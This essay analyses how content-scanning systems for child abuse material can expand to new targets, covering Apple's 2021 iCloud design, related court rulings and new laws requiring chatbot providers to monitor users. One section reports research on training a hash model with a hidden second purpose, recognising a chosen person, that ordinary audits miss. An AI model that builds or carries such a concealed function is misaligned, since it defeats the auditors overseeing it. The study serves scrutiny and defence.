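Defenders of scanning reply that a flag is not an accusation, because a person can check it before the company tells the police, and the system can wait until an account has several matches, as Apple planned in 2021. Both safeguards work well against random errors.

Suppose a scanner wrongly flags one photograph in 1,000, and each of 100 million innocent users has 1,000 photographs. (The figures are invented, and the errors are assumed to be independent.)

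| Matches needed before anyone reviews an account | Innocent accounts reviewed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 63 million |
| 5 | about 370,000 |
| 10 | about 10 |

A threshold of ten thus removes almost all the errors in this example. It works less well for someone with 10,000 photographs, who has a better than even chance of reaching ten wrong flags. Real errors are also correlated. A parent who photographs a child in the bath may take 20 similar pictures, and a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. A threshold also lets an offender keep a few illegal images undetected, and it is poorly suited to detecting grooming because the purpose there is to intervene early.

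Human review can remove many of the remaining errors, but how long it takes depends on the target. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for a picture, a million flags take about 8,300 hours, or roughly 1,000 people working for a day. A very large company could staff that. Conversations take longer to review, and so do decisions about consent, which may require contacting the people involved. The NCA's 200 staff assessed about 500 alerts each per year. Police forces also fall behind. In 2023 Sweden ran a national operation to deal with reports that officers had set aside, some as early as 2018.

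Reviewers are less reliable when the software makes convincing mistakes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested this with face recognition, showing about 200 people pairs of faces selected by each of four commercial algorithms. How often they accepted a false match depended on the algorithm and its settings, and one algorithm's false matches were especially hard to tell from true ones. Comparing faces is a different task from judging abuse images, but the result is a reason to test the reviewer and the software together.

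Human review protects innocent people from being reported to the police, but it lets strangers see their private material. In the calculation with a false positive rate of 0.1%, reviewers would look at a million harmless private items to find 900 illegal ones. On an end-to-end encrypted service, the app would also have to send those items to someone outside the conversation. Anderson argues that using moderators to sort the output of text scanners amounts to mass surveillance, whatever the moderators decide. That objection is much weaker for strict hash matching, where reviewers would see about one harmless item among the same billion scanned.

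Adding targets also strains human review. If a company's false positives double, it can hire more reviewers, spend less time on each item, or report matches without checking them, and the last two are cheaper. A legislature that approved scanning because a person would check every match would need to ask whether that still happens after the extension.

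## Whether engineering can tie a scanner to one target

A company that promises human review can later drop it, so some engineers have tried to build limits into the scanner that would be difficult to change, or at least hard to change unnoticed. Apple made the fullest attempt in August 2021, with a plan to search for known CSAM in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Apple never launched the system but published the design in detail, and researchers have since tested how much its safeguards could guarantee.

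### Apple's plan for iCloud Photos

Apple (2021) wanted users to be confident that the system searched only for CSAM without having to trust Apple, or any group of organisations under a single government. Its plan had six main parts.

1. When a user uploads a photograph to iCloud Photos, the phone computes a perceptual hash with an algorithm called NeuralHash. If the user has switched iCloud Photos off, the phone hashes nothing.
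2. The phone holds the hash list in encrypted form, as part of the operating system, so the user cannot read it.
3. The phone compares the photograph with the encrypted list but cannot learn the result. It attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" to the upload, containing the result and a low-resolution copy of the picture.
4. Apple's servers can open an account's vouchers only after the account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches, and then only the vouchers for matching pictures. Phones also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple cannot count the matches in accounts below the threshold.
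5. The server checks the opened copies with a second, independent hash. An Apple employee then looks at them and, if they show CSAM, closes the account and reports it to NCMEC.
6. A hash enters the list only if child-safety organisations under at least two different governments have submitted it independently.

Apple compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with NCMEC's hashes and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much higher error rate of one in a million, and chose the threshold so that an innocent account had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching it. At the assumed rate, and if errors are independent, a user would need almost six million photographs for the chance of 30 false matches to reach one in a trillion.

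The threshold therefore handled random errors well, but function creep is a deliberate change. Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk re-examined the plan in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, separating what cryptography guaranteed from what depended on software or human decisions. The table applies that distinction to the ways a scanner's scope can widen.

| Part of the plan | Extension it was meant to block | What the limit depended on |
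|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash finds only copies of listed images | Method: searching for new material | Apple's software |
| The phone hashes only uploads to iCloud Photos | Place: searching other files on the phone | Apple's software |
| Cryptographic matching | Consequence: Apple examining pictures that do not match | Cryptography |
| Match threshold | Consequence: acting on a few matches | Cryptography, but Apple chose the number |
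| Human review | Target: reporting content other than CSAM | Apple's employees and their instructions |
| Two-jurisdiction rule | Target: listing other content under pressure from one government | Apple and the child-safety organisations |

The table omits the hidden list because it did not prevent any extension of the scanning. The list kept the hashes from users, which also made improper entries harder to find. Nothing in the design addressed legal force or duration.

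Canetti and colleagues show how easily a description of a scanning system can overstate what the system guarantees. "The system reveals only CSAM" sounds almost the same as "the system reveals only images that an NCMEC administrator has designated as CSAM", but the second statement can be true even if the administrator is mistaken or dishonest. The cryptography guaranteed less than either statement, ensuring only that the pictures Apple saw matched whatever list Apple had loaded.

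### Why critics were not satisfied

US law did not let Apple inspect NCMEC's collection, so Apple assumed that error or coercion could add images that were not CSAM. Apple said the two-jurisdiction rule would discard such an entry, and that if one got through, reviewers would see that the picture was not CSAM and file no report. Someone who wanted to search for political images would have had to corrupt two organisations and Apple's reviewers.

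This rule is a strong defence against a single dishonest curator. Abelson and colleagues replied that it depended on Apple being willing and able to follow its own rules. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed a voting app linked to Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store. Governments can also cooperate, and Abelson and colleagues asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus jointly submitted a list. The rule would also be weaker if the child-safety organisations copied entries from one another.

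They added that Apple would need only a small change to the software to lower the threshold of 30 or to scan pictures that a user had never tried to upload. People can find ways around a scanner, which makes it less useful but doesn't limit what its operator may search for.

Apple's plan for audits was narrower than critics wanted. It intended to publish a short code computed from the encrypted list, which users could compare with the code on their own phones. An auditor could confirm that Apple had combined the organisations' lists correctly, but would not see the original images. An audit could therefore have shown that Apple added nothing, but not whether the organisations had added illegitimate images. Legitimate additions would also have changed the published code, so a change alone would not have been suspicious.

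The critics disagreed with Apple about whether everyone would receive the same list. Apple pointed out that it distributed one operating system worldwide and that security researchers could inspect it. Canetti and colleagues count the lack of any way to ensure identical lists among the main criticisms of the plan. Both points are fair, because inspection might expose a special version for one country but would not prevent Apple from making one. Still, outsiders can inspect a phone more easily than a company's servers. Abelson and colleagues concede that the public sees little of how existing scanners on servers acquire their targets.

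Canetti and colleagues also found a weakness that they believe nobody had discussed publicly in several years of debate. Apple saves storage space with convergent encryption, which derives a file's key from the file itself, so identical files remain identical after encryption. This could identify users who had some listed images but fewer than the threshold. A company with a copy of another file, such as a banned cartoon, could also look for accounts that store exactly the same file, without changing the hash list or even having a scanner.

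### The withdrawal

Apple postponed the launch in September 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that the planned auditor did not reassure privacy advocates, because they objected to the approach itself. EFF had delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures.

In December 2022 Apple abandoned the plan, under which the scanner would have reported to the company. "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data," it said in a statement reproduced by Gizmodo. It chose to invest more in Communication Safety instead, a feature that warns children about nude pictures in their messages. According to Apple's 2021 description, a classifier on the child's phone checks the pictures and Apple does not learn the result.

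Apple explained its reasons more fully in an August 2023 letter to a child-safety group. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) identifies the writer as Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety. Apple now thought it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users", as quoted in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024). According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), Neuenschwander warned that the scanning would give data thieves new openings, could lead to bulk surveillance, and could create "a desire to search other encrypted messaging systems across content types".

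The last of these is the critics' prediction of function creep, which Apple had answered in 2021 by promising to refuse every request to add other images. Apple's change of mind matters because it knew its safeguards better than anyone. However, it was also defending an unpopular withdrawal to a group that wanted the scanning, and it had never run the system.

### A hash function with a hidden second purpose

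Apple's safeguards mostly protected the list. Jain and colleagues asked what a dishonest supplier of the hash function could do. Functions like NeuralHash are trained models, so their training determines which pictures they treat as similar. Abelson and colleagues had warned in 2021 that someone could train a model to pick out one person and misreport their photographs as abuse images.

Jain and colleagues trained each of ten models both to find edited copies of listed images and to recognise one chosen person in photographs it had never processed. They used a million images for the first task and 100 photographs of the chosen person for the second. For comparison, they trained ten ordinary models for the first task alone. The table gives median results.

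| Measure | Ordinary models | Dual-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Precision in finding copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photographs of the chosen person flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Photographs of others wrongly flagged as the chosen person, per million | 5.7 | 82.7 |
| New photographs recognised when searching for anyone else | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| All false flags per million general photographs | 2,873 | 2,774 |

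Recognition varied considerably from one chosen person to another. A single model trained to recognise all ten people still flagged 51.3% of their new photographs. With a much stricter matching threshold, the models for one person flagged 65.5%.

An outside auditor would have had little reason for suspicion. The dual-purpose models were as good as ordinary models at finding copies and produced about as many false flags overall. They did not recognise faces in general, and their internal activity looked much the same whether or not a picture contained a face. The hash list needed only one extra entry per person, and the picture behind that entry could pass for ordinary illegal material, so it would probably have passed the image audit that Levy and Robinson propose.

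The second purpose could be detected, and Jain and colleagues do not claim otherwise. An auditor who tested the system with photographs of the chosen person would notice that it flagged them far too often, but the auditor would have to know whom to test for. Someone who could examine the training data and repeat the training would have a better chance of detecting it.

The experiment also assumes that whoever supplies the hash function can see the flagged pictures. Under Apple's plan, reviewers would have seen nothing until an account had 30 matches, and they would have discarded an ordinary portrait. A system that sent every match straight to a public authority would lack both protections.

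Even then, the search would be imprecise. Suppose a billion photographs of people include 100 of the chosen person. At the measured rates, the scanner would flag about 67 of those 100 and about 83,000 photographs of other people. That is too many to act on directly, but an agency could sort them quickly with ordinary face-recognition software. Operators can avoid this particular risk by using a published hash function that contains no trained model, such as PDQ.

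### What cryptography can prove about a list

Publishing a hash list would be the simplest way to let outsiders check it, but the hashes are sensitive. Hawkes and colleagues trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity photographs, using a graphics card released in 2015. It produced approximate portraits from hashes alone, often preserving hair colour and face shape. This worked to some extent for all four hash functions they tested, including PDQ and NeuralHash. They recommend protecting hashes almost as carefully as the original images, which is important when the images show abused children.

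Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove facts about a list that stays secret. A few days after Apple's announcement, Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) argued that the company's privacy claims meant little without accountability, but that cryptography could provide some of it. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) developed three such methods.

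The first proves that outside groups have approved the list. A company could, for example, seek approval from children's charities and civil liberties organisations in several countries, and anyone could verify that they had given it. The public would still have to trust these groups to examine the images competently and resist pressure.

With the second method, an operator can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list without revealing what the list contains. A newspaper could ask for this proof about a well-known photograph of a protest. The proof is stronger than a promise, but it covers only the pictures that someone thinks to ask about, so a government could still add an obscure leaflet to the list.

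The third method ensures that users eventually learn when their content has been falsely matched. Under Apple's plan, a reviewer who found no CSAM would have referred the case to engineers, and the document did not mention telling the user. Notification comes too late to protect the user's privacy, but it could be the most useful of the three methods against function creep. If people with political pictures started receiving notices, they could tell journalists. This would work only if the operator could not suppress a notice by labelling the match correct.

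Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) compares proposed systems on proof of origin, proof of consistency and auditability as separate properties. One proof does not replace another, since a list might be identical on every phone and still contain something it should not.

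Two of these researchers were already more pessimistic about a system of their own. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021), which appeared shortly before Apple's announcement, presented private image-matching methods that were practical on mobile phones. It described the targets as harmful media "such as child sexual abuse material and extremist content", so the design was not specific to CSAM. In a Washington Post article listed by Princeton CITP, the two later wrote that they had "concluded the tech was dangerous", mainly because a service could switch to a different list without users noticing.

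Their warning deserves more weight than a general prediction about politics because it is about a property of a system they had built. Their later work with Scheffler makes it riskier for an operator to substitute a new target secretly, but does not stop the operator from choosing one openly.

### What it takes to add a target

The work needed to give a scanner a new target depends heavily on the kind of scanner.

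| Scanner | What the operator changes | Work required | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | The list | Collect the new images and add their hashes | That the list changed, but not what the new images show |
| Classifier | The model's parameters | Collect and label examples, retrain the model and test it | That the model changed, and how it behaves on their own tests |
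| Language model with a written policy | The instructions | Rewrite the policy and test it | The wording, if the operator publishes it and proves that the system uses it |

Strict hash matching is the most accurate kind of scanning but also among the easiest to redirect, while a classifier trained only on abuse images is harder to redirect but makes more mistakes. A legislature therefore cannot get both few errors and a fixed target simply by choosing between them.

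Retraining a scanner for a new target is easier than it was in 2021, because language models can now label many of the examples that people used to label by hand. Models that follow a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron 3.5, need only a new policy, not retraining. A legislature that approves one of them for CSAM therefore also puts a general-purpose scanner in place.

An engineer could restrict a scanner that follows a written policy by fixing the policy's text inside a signed app and publishing a hash of both the text and the model. Changing any word of the policy would then require an app update, and researchers could detect the update and read the new wording.

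The policy's wording might still be too broad. If an operator replaced "sexual images of children" with "material harmful to children", the policy could cover information about drugs or suicide, both of which Russia's child-protection register included. A new version of the model might also flag different content under the same wording. To find such changes, auditors would need to test the scanner on a fixed set of examples, including political and medical content it should ignore, before and after every update.

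### Limits that engineering can enforce

Engineering can strictly limit what one version of a scanner reveals. Cryptography can keep the operator from reading pictures that do not match, withhold matches until an account reaches a threshold, and make a list unusable unless several organisations have signed it. A scanner that only blocks files and cannot contact anyone cannot report its user. These limits protect against a curious employee, a thief who breaks into the server, or a government that controls only one of the organisations.

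Technical safeguards are much weaker against the company that supplies the software. A phone accepts updates signed by its maker, and an update can replace the list, the threshold and the code that enforces them. Engineering can mostly just make such changes visible. Researchers might discover that phones in one country have a different list, or that the threshold has fallen from 30 to five. This prevents function creep only if someone with the power to stop the change pays attention. Researchers may also completely miss a purpose hidden in a trained model.

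No design can prevent other extensions, such as a parliament's decision to widen the definition of illegal content. Code on a phone cannot control how long the police keep a report, what else they use it for, or whether a temporary permission becomes permanent. A well-protected scanner also cannot stop a company from installing another one beside it, as Sky did when it built a separate system for copyright blocking. A government with the legal power to dictate a company's software can also order the company to remove the technical limits.

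## Whether legal limits hold

If a government can order a company to remove technical limits, the last safeguard is a legal rule that the government itself must obey. In Europe, such rules come from EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights, and in the United States they come from the Constitution. Courts have tested several of these rules in cases about filters, stored data and encryption. The courts have mostly restricted how a search works and what happens to the results, and have much less often restricted which harms it may cover.

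### The EU ban on general monitoring

Since 2000, EU law has forbidden member states to impose a general obligation on internet services to monitor what their users transmit or store. The rule first appeared in the E-Commerce Directive, and the Digital Services Act repeats it. Monitoring "in a specific case" remains lawful, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has had to decide what that means. The ban covers only obligations, not voluntary scanning by companies, so it does not affect the EU's temporary exemption.

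A Brussels court ordered Scarlet, a Belgian internet provider, to stop its customers from using file-sharing software to exchange any music represented by SABAM, a rights society. To comply, Scarlet would have had to identify the file-sharing traffic, find the protected works in it, decide which ones customers were sharing unlawfully, and block those. In *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), the CJEU held that this required "active observation of all electronic communications" on the network and was therefore general monitoring.

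The judges also weighed copyright, which is not absolute, against other rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights: the provider's freedom to run its business and the customers' rights to data protection and to receive and share information. The filter might have blocked lawful files, since copyright exceptions differ between countries. The judges also objected that the order had no time limit and would have protected works not yet created. A hash list that a curator can keep extending without a new order is open-ended in the same way.

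Eight years later, in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the CJEU allowed a search of a whole platform. A Facebook user had insulted an Austrian Green politician in a public comment, and an Austrian court ordered Facebook to remove the comment and anything with an equivalent meaning. The CJEU held that a national court which has found a statement illegal may require the platform to remove identical copies, whoever posted them. The national court may also require the platform to remove reworded versions if the message is essentially the same and the order gives details such as the victim's name. But the rewording must not be so different that the platform has to make "an independent assessment" of it.

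Facebook has to search everyone's posts to find copies of one comment. Angelopoulos and Senftleben (2021) argue in *An Endless Odyssey?* that this is still general monitoring, however precisely a court defines the target. They are right about what the software does, and the reasoning in *Scarlet* supports them. Stanford CIS notes that the judgment lets lawmakers require automated filters for specific content but seems to prevent courts from requiring employees to review what the filters do. Defenders of scanning rely on human review as one of the main safeguards.

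The third case tested the 2019 copyright directive, which requires large sharing platforms to make "best efforts" against pirated works but does not order anyone to filter. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU found that platforms had to use automatic filters in practice, and that the EU institutions had been unable to suggest an alternative at the hearing. The court held the legislature responsible for the resulting restriction on free expression. A legislature therefore cannot avoid judicial review by setting a goal and letting companies choose how to scan.

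The court upheld the directive because of its safeguards. Platforms must not block lawful uploads, and "best efforts" are not enough to meet that duty. They only have to act when rights-holders have given them information, and they need not block anything they would have to assess independently. Users can complain, and a person must review the complaint.

| Judgment | Who defined the target | Main question | Result |
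|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet, 2011 | A rights society, for present and future works | Must the provider examine everyone's communications? | Filter refused |
| Glawischnig-Piesczek, 2019 | A court, for one statement | Can software find the content without an independent assessment? | Search allowed |
| Poland, 2022 | Rights-holders, for works they identify | Do the safeguards protect lawful uploads? | Filtering upheld |

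The CJEU's test changed between 2011, when an order was unlawful if it made a provider examine everyone's communications, and 2019, when the question was how much judgement the search required. The cases also differed because Scarlet carried private traffic, while the comment on Facebook was public. But that does not fully explain the change, because in 2012 the court had also refused a general copyright filter on a social network. In 2022 it still cited the 2012 ruling for the principle that a filter must adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content. The judges considered each new order carefully but never openly replaced the old test.

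The newer test restricts the method of scanning more than the target. A compulsory search for known CSAM, terrorist recordings or pirated films might pass it, because software only has to compare files with a list. An order to detect grooming should fail, because detection depends on what a conversation means. Both later cases also concerned content that users had shared publicly. An order to scan private messages would also interfere with the confidentiality of communications, so it would need a stronger justification. The case law therefore gives the European Parliament's negotiators good arguments against general detection orders, but some of them are wrong to claim that they would certainly win.

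Better language models could weaken this limit. In 2019, the CJEU reasoned that Facebook did not have to make its own assessment because it could use automated tools, and a government might say the same of a model that judges conversations. In that case, though, a court had already specified the illegal statement, whereas a grooming detector itself determines what counts as grooming. Because the ban is ordinary legislation, the EU legislature could also exempt a new scanning law from it, though that law would still have to comply with the Charter.

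### Limits on what stored data may be used for

Data protection law includes a rule aimed at function creep, called purpose limitation, under which an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Legislatures can make exceptions, and a French copyright scheme shows how courts control them.

In France, rights-holders collect the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) of people who share pirated works. A public agency, Arcom (formerly Hadopi), asks internet providers for the subscribers' names. The agency sends a first warning, then a second, and after a third offence it can refer the case to a prosecutor.

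The CJEU had previously allowed governments to make providers keep everyone's IP addresses only to fight serious crime or threats to national security. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), all 27 judges allowed this for criminal offences in general, including piracy, subject to four main conditions. According to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*, the judges reasoned that an IP address may be the only means of identifying an online offender, and that refusing access would risk "systemic impunity".

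- Providers must keep identity data, IP addresses, and other traffic and location data strictly separate, so that nobody can combine them into a profile.
- Officials may use the addresses only to identify suspects and take action against them. They may not track what those people do online.
- A court or independent body must give its approval before the agency links the same person to pirated works for a third time, and this review cannot be fully automated.
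- An independent body must regularly check the system for misuse and reliability.

La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), by one of the groups that brought the case, calls the ruling a "major U-turn" that allows mass access to data for petty purposes. The group is right that the ruling lowered the threshold from serious crime to any crime, which extended the purposes for which the state may use stored data. But the judges considered this extension openly and strictly banned any other use of the addresses.

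The French scheme did not meet the new conditions. On 30 April 2026, two years later, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in favour of the campaigners. According to the court's *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2026), the culture minister had argued that the four main internet providers already stored the data separately. The judges replied that no law required the providers to do so for this purpose. They also objected that Arcom could make the third link without outside approval. According to the court's *Protecting copyright from piracy*, the government must change the scheme. In the meantime, Arcom may still send the first two warnings, and for minor offences it may identify people only from properly separated data.

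The limit held, but enforcing it took years. The decree behind the scheme dated from 2010, and the French court's final decision came almost five years after it referred questions to the CJEU. The interim rules also have a weakness, because for serious offences, including criminal copyright infringement, Arcom does not have to check how a provider stored the data. French law can treat an act of file sharing either as that offence or as the minor offence of gross negligence in securing an internet connection, so the protection depends partly on which offence someone reports.

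These judgments give opponents of function creep a useful standard, because they require the law itself to keep data separate rather than relying on an operator's good practice. But somebody had to know about the scheme and be willing to sue for years. If a police force quietly reused scanning reports, that would be harder to challenge, because the police would not send letters to the people they identified, as Arcom does.

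### Encryption and Podchasov v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence under Article 8. In *Podchasov v. Russia*, which the ECtHR decided in February 2024, a Telegram user challenged a Russian law that required messaging services to store the content of all communications for six months and data about them for a year. The law also required messaging services to give security agencies access and help them decrypt messages.

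Telegram had said that it could not decrypt particular suspects' end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening encryption for everyone. The ECtHR accepted this, partly because the Russian government offered nothing to refute it. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2024), the judges said that a backdoor would apparently make "routine, general and indiscriminate surveillance" technically possible and that criminals could exploit the backdoor. They concluded that the duty to decrypt was disproportionate.

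The ruling makes compulsory client-side scanning much harder to defend, especially if the scanner reports people to the authorities. The judges objected that Russia's measure could not be confined to suspects, which is equally true of a scanner on every phone. A system that only blocks known files would be easier to justify. Patrick Breyer goes too far, though, when he says the ruling makes the client-side scanning in the Commission's 2022 proposal "clearly illegal". The case was about storing and decrypting messages, while a scanner on a phone could report only matches and leave the encryption keys alone. Another government could also bring expert evidence, which Russia did not.

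*Podchasov* is less useful for stopping governments from adding new targets. Under Article 8, a state must pursue a legitimate aim, and the ECtHR readily accepted that Russia did. The court mentioned terrorism, drug trafficking, human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children as threats that states face. A government that extended a child abuse scanner to drug dealing would have little trouble naming a legitimate aim, but it would still have to show that the scanning was necessary and included adequate safeguards.

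The ruling has not protected Russian users, because Russia had left the Convention in September 2022 and does not carry out such judgments. In a later case, *Vorobyev and Others*, the ECtHR again condemned the same legislation, saying that generalised access to messages without sufficient safeguards "impairs the very essence" of the right to private life. The precedent matters more in countries that still accept the court's authority, including Britain, where a Technology Notice requiring an encrypted service to scan messages would probably face this argument.

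### Compelled scanning in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police normally need a warrant based on probable cause to search a phone. The amendment does not bind a private company that scans for its own reasons, and US courts have generally treated voluntary scanning for CSAM as a private search, even though companies must report what they find.

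If a law forces a company to search its users, the company probably acts as the government's agent, and the search has to meet the constitutional standard. Lawfare's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning* explains that this would be difficult because a mandatory scanner searches everyone without any suspicion of wrongdoing, and users can hardly be said to consent to software they cannot refuse. A judge who found the scan unconstitutional could exclude the resulting evidence, so the mandate might help some offenders escape conviction.

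Strong government encouragement may have the same legal effect as an order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed private railways to conduct but did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged the tests. An American law that recommended scanning, or made legal immunity depend on it, might therefore also turn companies into government agents, whose searches the Fourth Amendment restricts.

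Supporters of a mandate have a serious reply in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). The Supreme Court held that police could use a drug-sniffing dog to check a car during a lawful traffic stop without specific suspicion of drugs, because the dog revealed only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. A scanner that revealed only known CSAM might qualify for the same treatment, though Lawfare considers the question open.

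If judges accepted that argument, it would fit CSAM much better than most other targets. People may lawfully possess a terrorist recording, an intimate picture a partner sent them, or a film they bought. Scanning for these would reveal lawful private content, so the argument that permitted scanning for CSAM would not extend to them. The argument would also fit strict hash matching better than a classifier, whose mistakes expose innocent pictures. It also would not cover anything else police examine after a match. In 2016 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Ackerman* that NCMEC had conducted a government search when it opened an email and attachments other than the one AOL had matched.

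The Fourth Amendment may therefore be unusually effective at keeping compulsory scanning from expanding to new targets. As a side effect, it leaves the United States dependent on voluntary scanning, for which no statute sets a closed list of targets. It also gives users in other countries little protection if their own governments order an American company to scan their phones.

### What drafting can and cannot prevent

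Legislators can also write limits into a scanning law itself. Six tools are especially relevant to function creep.

| Tool | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of purposes | An authority ordering a search for an unlisted harm | Another law widens a term on the list |
| Fresh legislation for each addition | A minister or regulator adding a target alone | Parliament approves several changes together or relies on its earlier vote |
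| Prior approval by a judge | A search without sufficient grounds | Officials can search without showing the approval, or there are too many cases to review |
| Expiry date | A permission continuing because nobody reconsiders it | Renewal becomes routine, or companies keep scanning anyway |
| Ban on secondary use | Police using a match to investigate something else | The reuse stays secret, or an exception is too broad |
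| Published audit | Unnoticed changes to a list or system | Nobody has to act on the findings |

A closed list of offences can still expand if the definitions behind it change. Britain's list of terrorism offences covers more speech whenever ministers ban another organisation. Drafters could prevent this by fixing the meaning of "terrorism" on the date the scanning law passes, so that later changes would apply to scanning only if parliament said so. They could also list the permitted methods and places, since a law that names only the target leaves room to switch from hash matching to classifiers. European judges may not require such detail. In the Polish case, the CJEU said that a law restricting rights must define the scope of the restriction, but it accepted the words "best efforts" because technology and services vary.

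A requirement for new legislation cannot stop a determined majority, because a parliament can usually repeal its own rules. It can still force a public debate, which Koops's test requires. It works best if each new target needs its own bill and its own evidence on errors. That would have made it harder for the Swedish government to rely on an old precedent in 2007.

A rule requiring a judge's approval works only if officials cannot easily search without it. Russian law required a court's authorisation to read stored messages, but security officials did not have to show it to the messaging service and had equipment that gave them direct access. The ECtHR called such a system "particularly prone to abuse". Officials cannot bypass the judge as easily if the service has to receive the order before it can begin a search. The number of cases also matters, and in the French piracy case it was part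 of the reason the CJEU did not require outside approval for the first two warnings. A judge may also agree to extend a system to a new use, as the High Court did when it let film studios use BT's child-abuse filter.

An expiry date forced a real decision when the EU exemption lapsed in April 2026, but several companies continued to scan. An expiry clause therefore needs a penalty for scanning after the deadline and an evaluation that legislators receive before they vote on renewal.

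The surest way to prevent secondary use is to keep no data that could be reused, as with a scanner that only blocks files and keeps no record. If investigators need reports, the law can set a short deletion period and make evidence from forbidden uses inadmissible in court. Inadmissibility gives investigators a reason to obey the limits even if no outsider is watching.

Audits are more effective when their results have consequences. A legislature could make permission to scan end unless an independent auditor publishes a satisfactory report each year. The operator would then have to prove that it had kept to its purpose, rather than leaving campaigners to discover a breach. But an audit would not catch a target that parliament itself had added in haste.

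None of these clauses can stop a later law from creating a second scanner with weaker rules. Constitutions and treaties can, but governments sometimes leave treaties. The EU ban on general monitoring stopped binding Britain at the end of 2020, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023.

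## Laws that require AI companies to monitor their users

Legislators now face the same drafting choices for AI chatbots. New York has required companies since November 2025 to look for signs of suicide risk in what people tell an AI companion, and California has done so since January 2026. Canada's Parliament is considering a broader duty. AI companies also voluntarily search conversations for many kinds of misuse, and governments have begun to build on that practice.

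### What the law required by December 2026

| Law | Status | What the provider must detect | What follows | Reports to the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | In force | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm | Referral to crisis services | None |
| California, SB 243 | In force | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm | Referral to crisis services | None |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | In committee | The same, and an intention to kill or seriously injure someone | Interruption and referral to a person | Recommended, under future guidelines |
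| UK, Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Ministers may make regulations | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| EU, Digital Services Act | In force for hosting services | Nothing | – | Compulsory if the service learns of a suspected crime that threatens life or safety |

New York requires AI companion companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). Companies that break the law risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day, as the lawyer Adine Mitrani explains in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), would also have covered physical and financial harm to other people. The final law left out both, but it expressly requires detection, whereas the earlier bill had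 only asked for a protocol to "address" such statements.

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not to customer-service bots, for example. Operators must publish their suicide protocols and, from July 2027, report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. An injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version also required regular outside audits and a count of how often suicidal thoughts came up. The final law has neither requirement, so the public will learn how many referrals a company made but not how many were mistaken or how many users it missed. Neither state's law expires.

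Canada's Bill C-34 goes further by requiring that a chatbot immediately break off and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt anyone. The first-reading text states that nothing in the bill requires operators to search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can only react to suicidal or threatening statements if software checks everything users write. The bill avoids an open contradiction because "harmful content" refers to a list of categories, such as incitement to violence, that does not seem to include a person's own suicidal thoughts.

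C-34 also exempts private messaging on social media, but has no such exemption for chatbots. The bill therefore covers a teenager who confides in a large chatbot service, but not one who sends the same words to a friend in a private message.

The new regulator would have to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, so reporting would be a recommendation. The threshold is low, since a company would need only reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person, and the danger need not be imminent. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and would turn to amendments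 in the new year.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* says that Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers close this gap by regulations. According to the ministers' *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the power covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or facilitate priority offences. Regulating the use of AI for these offences could require companies to examine users' requests. Ministers can already add priority offences by regulations, so the duty could grow without a new act.

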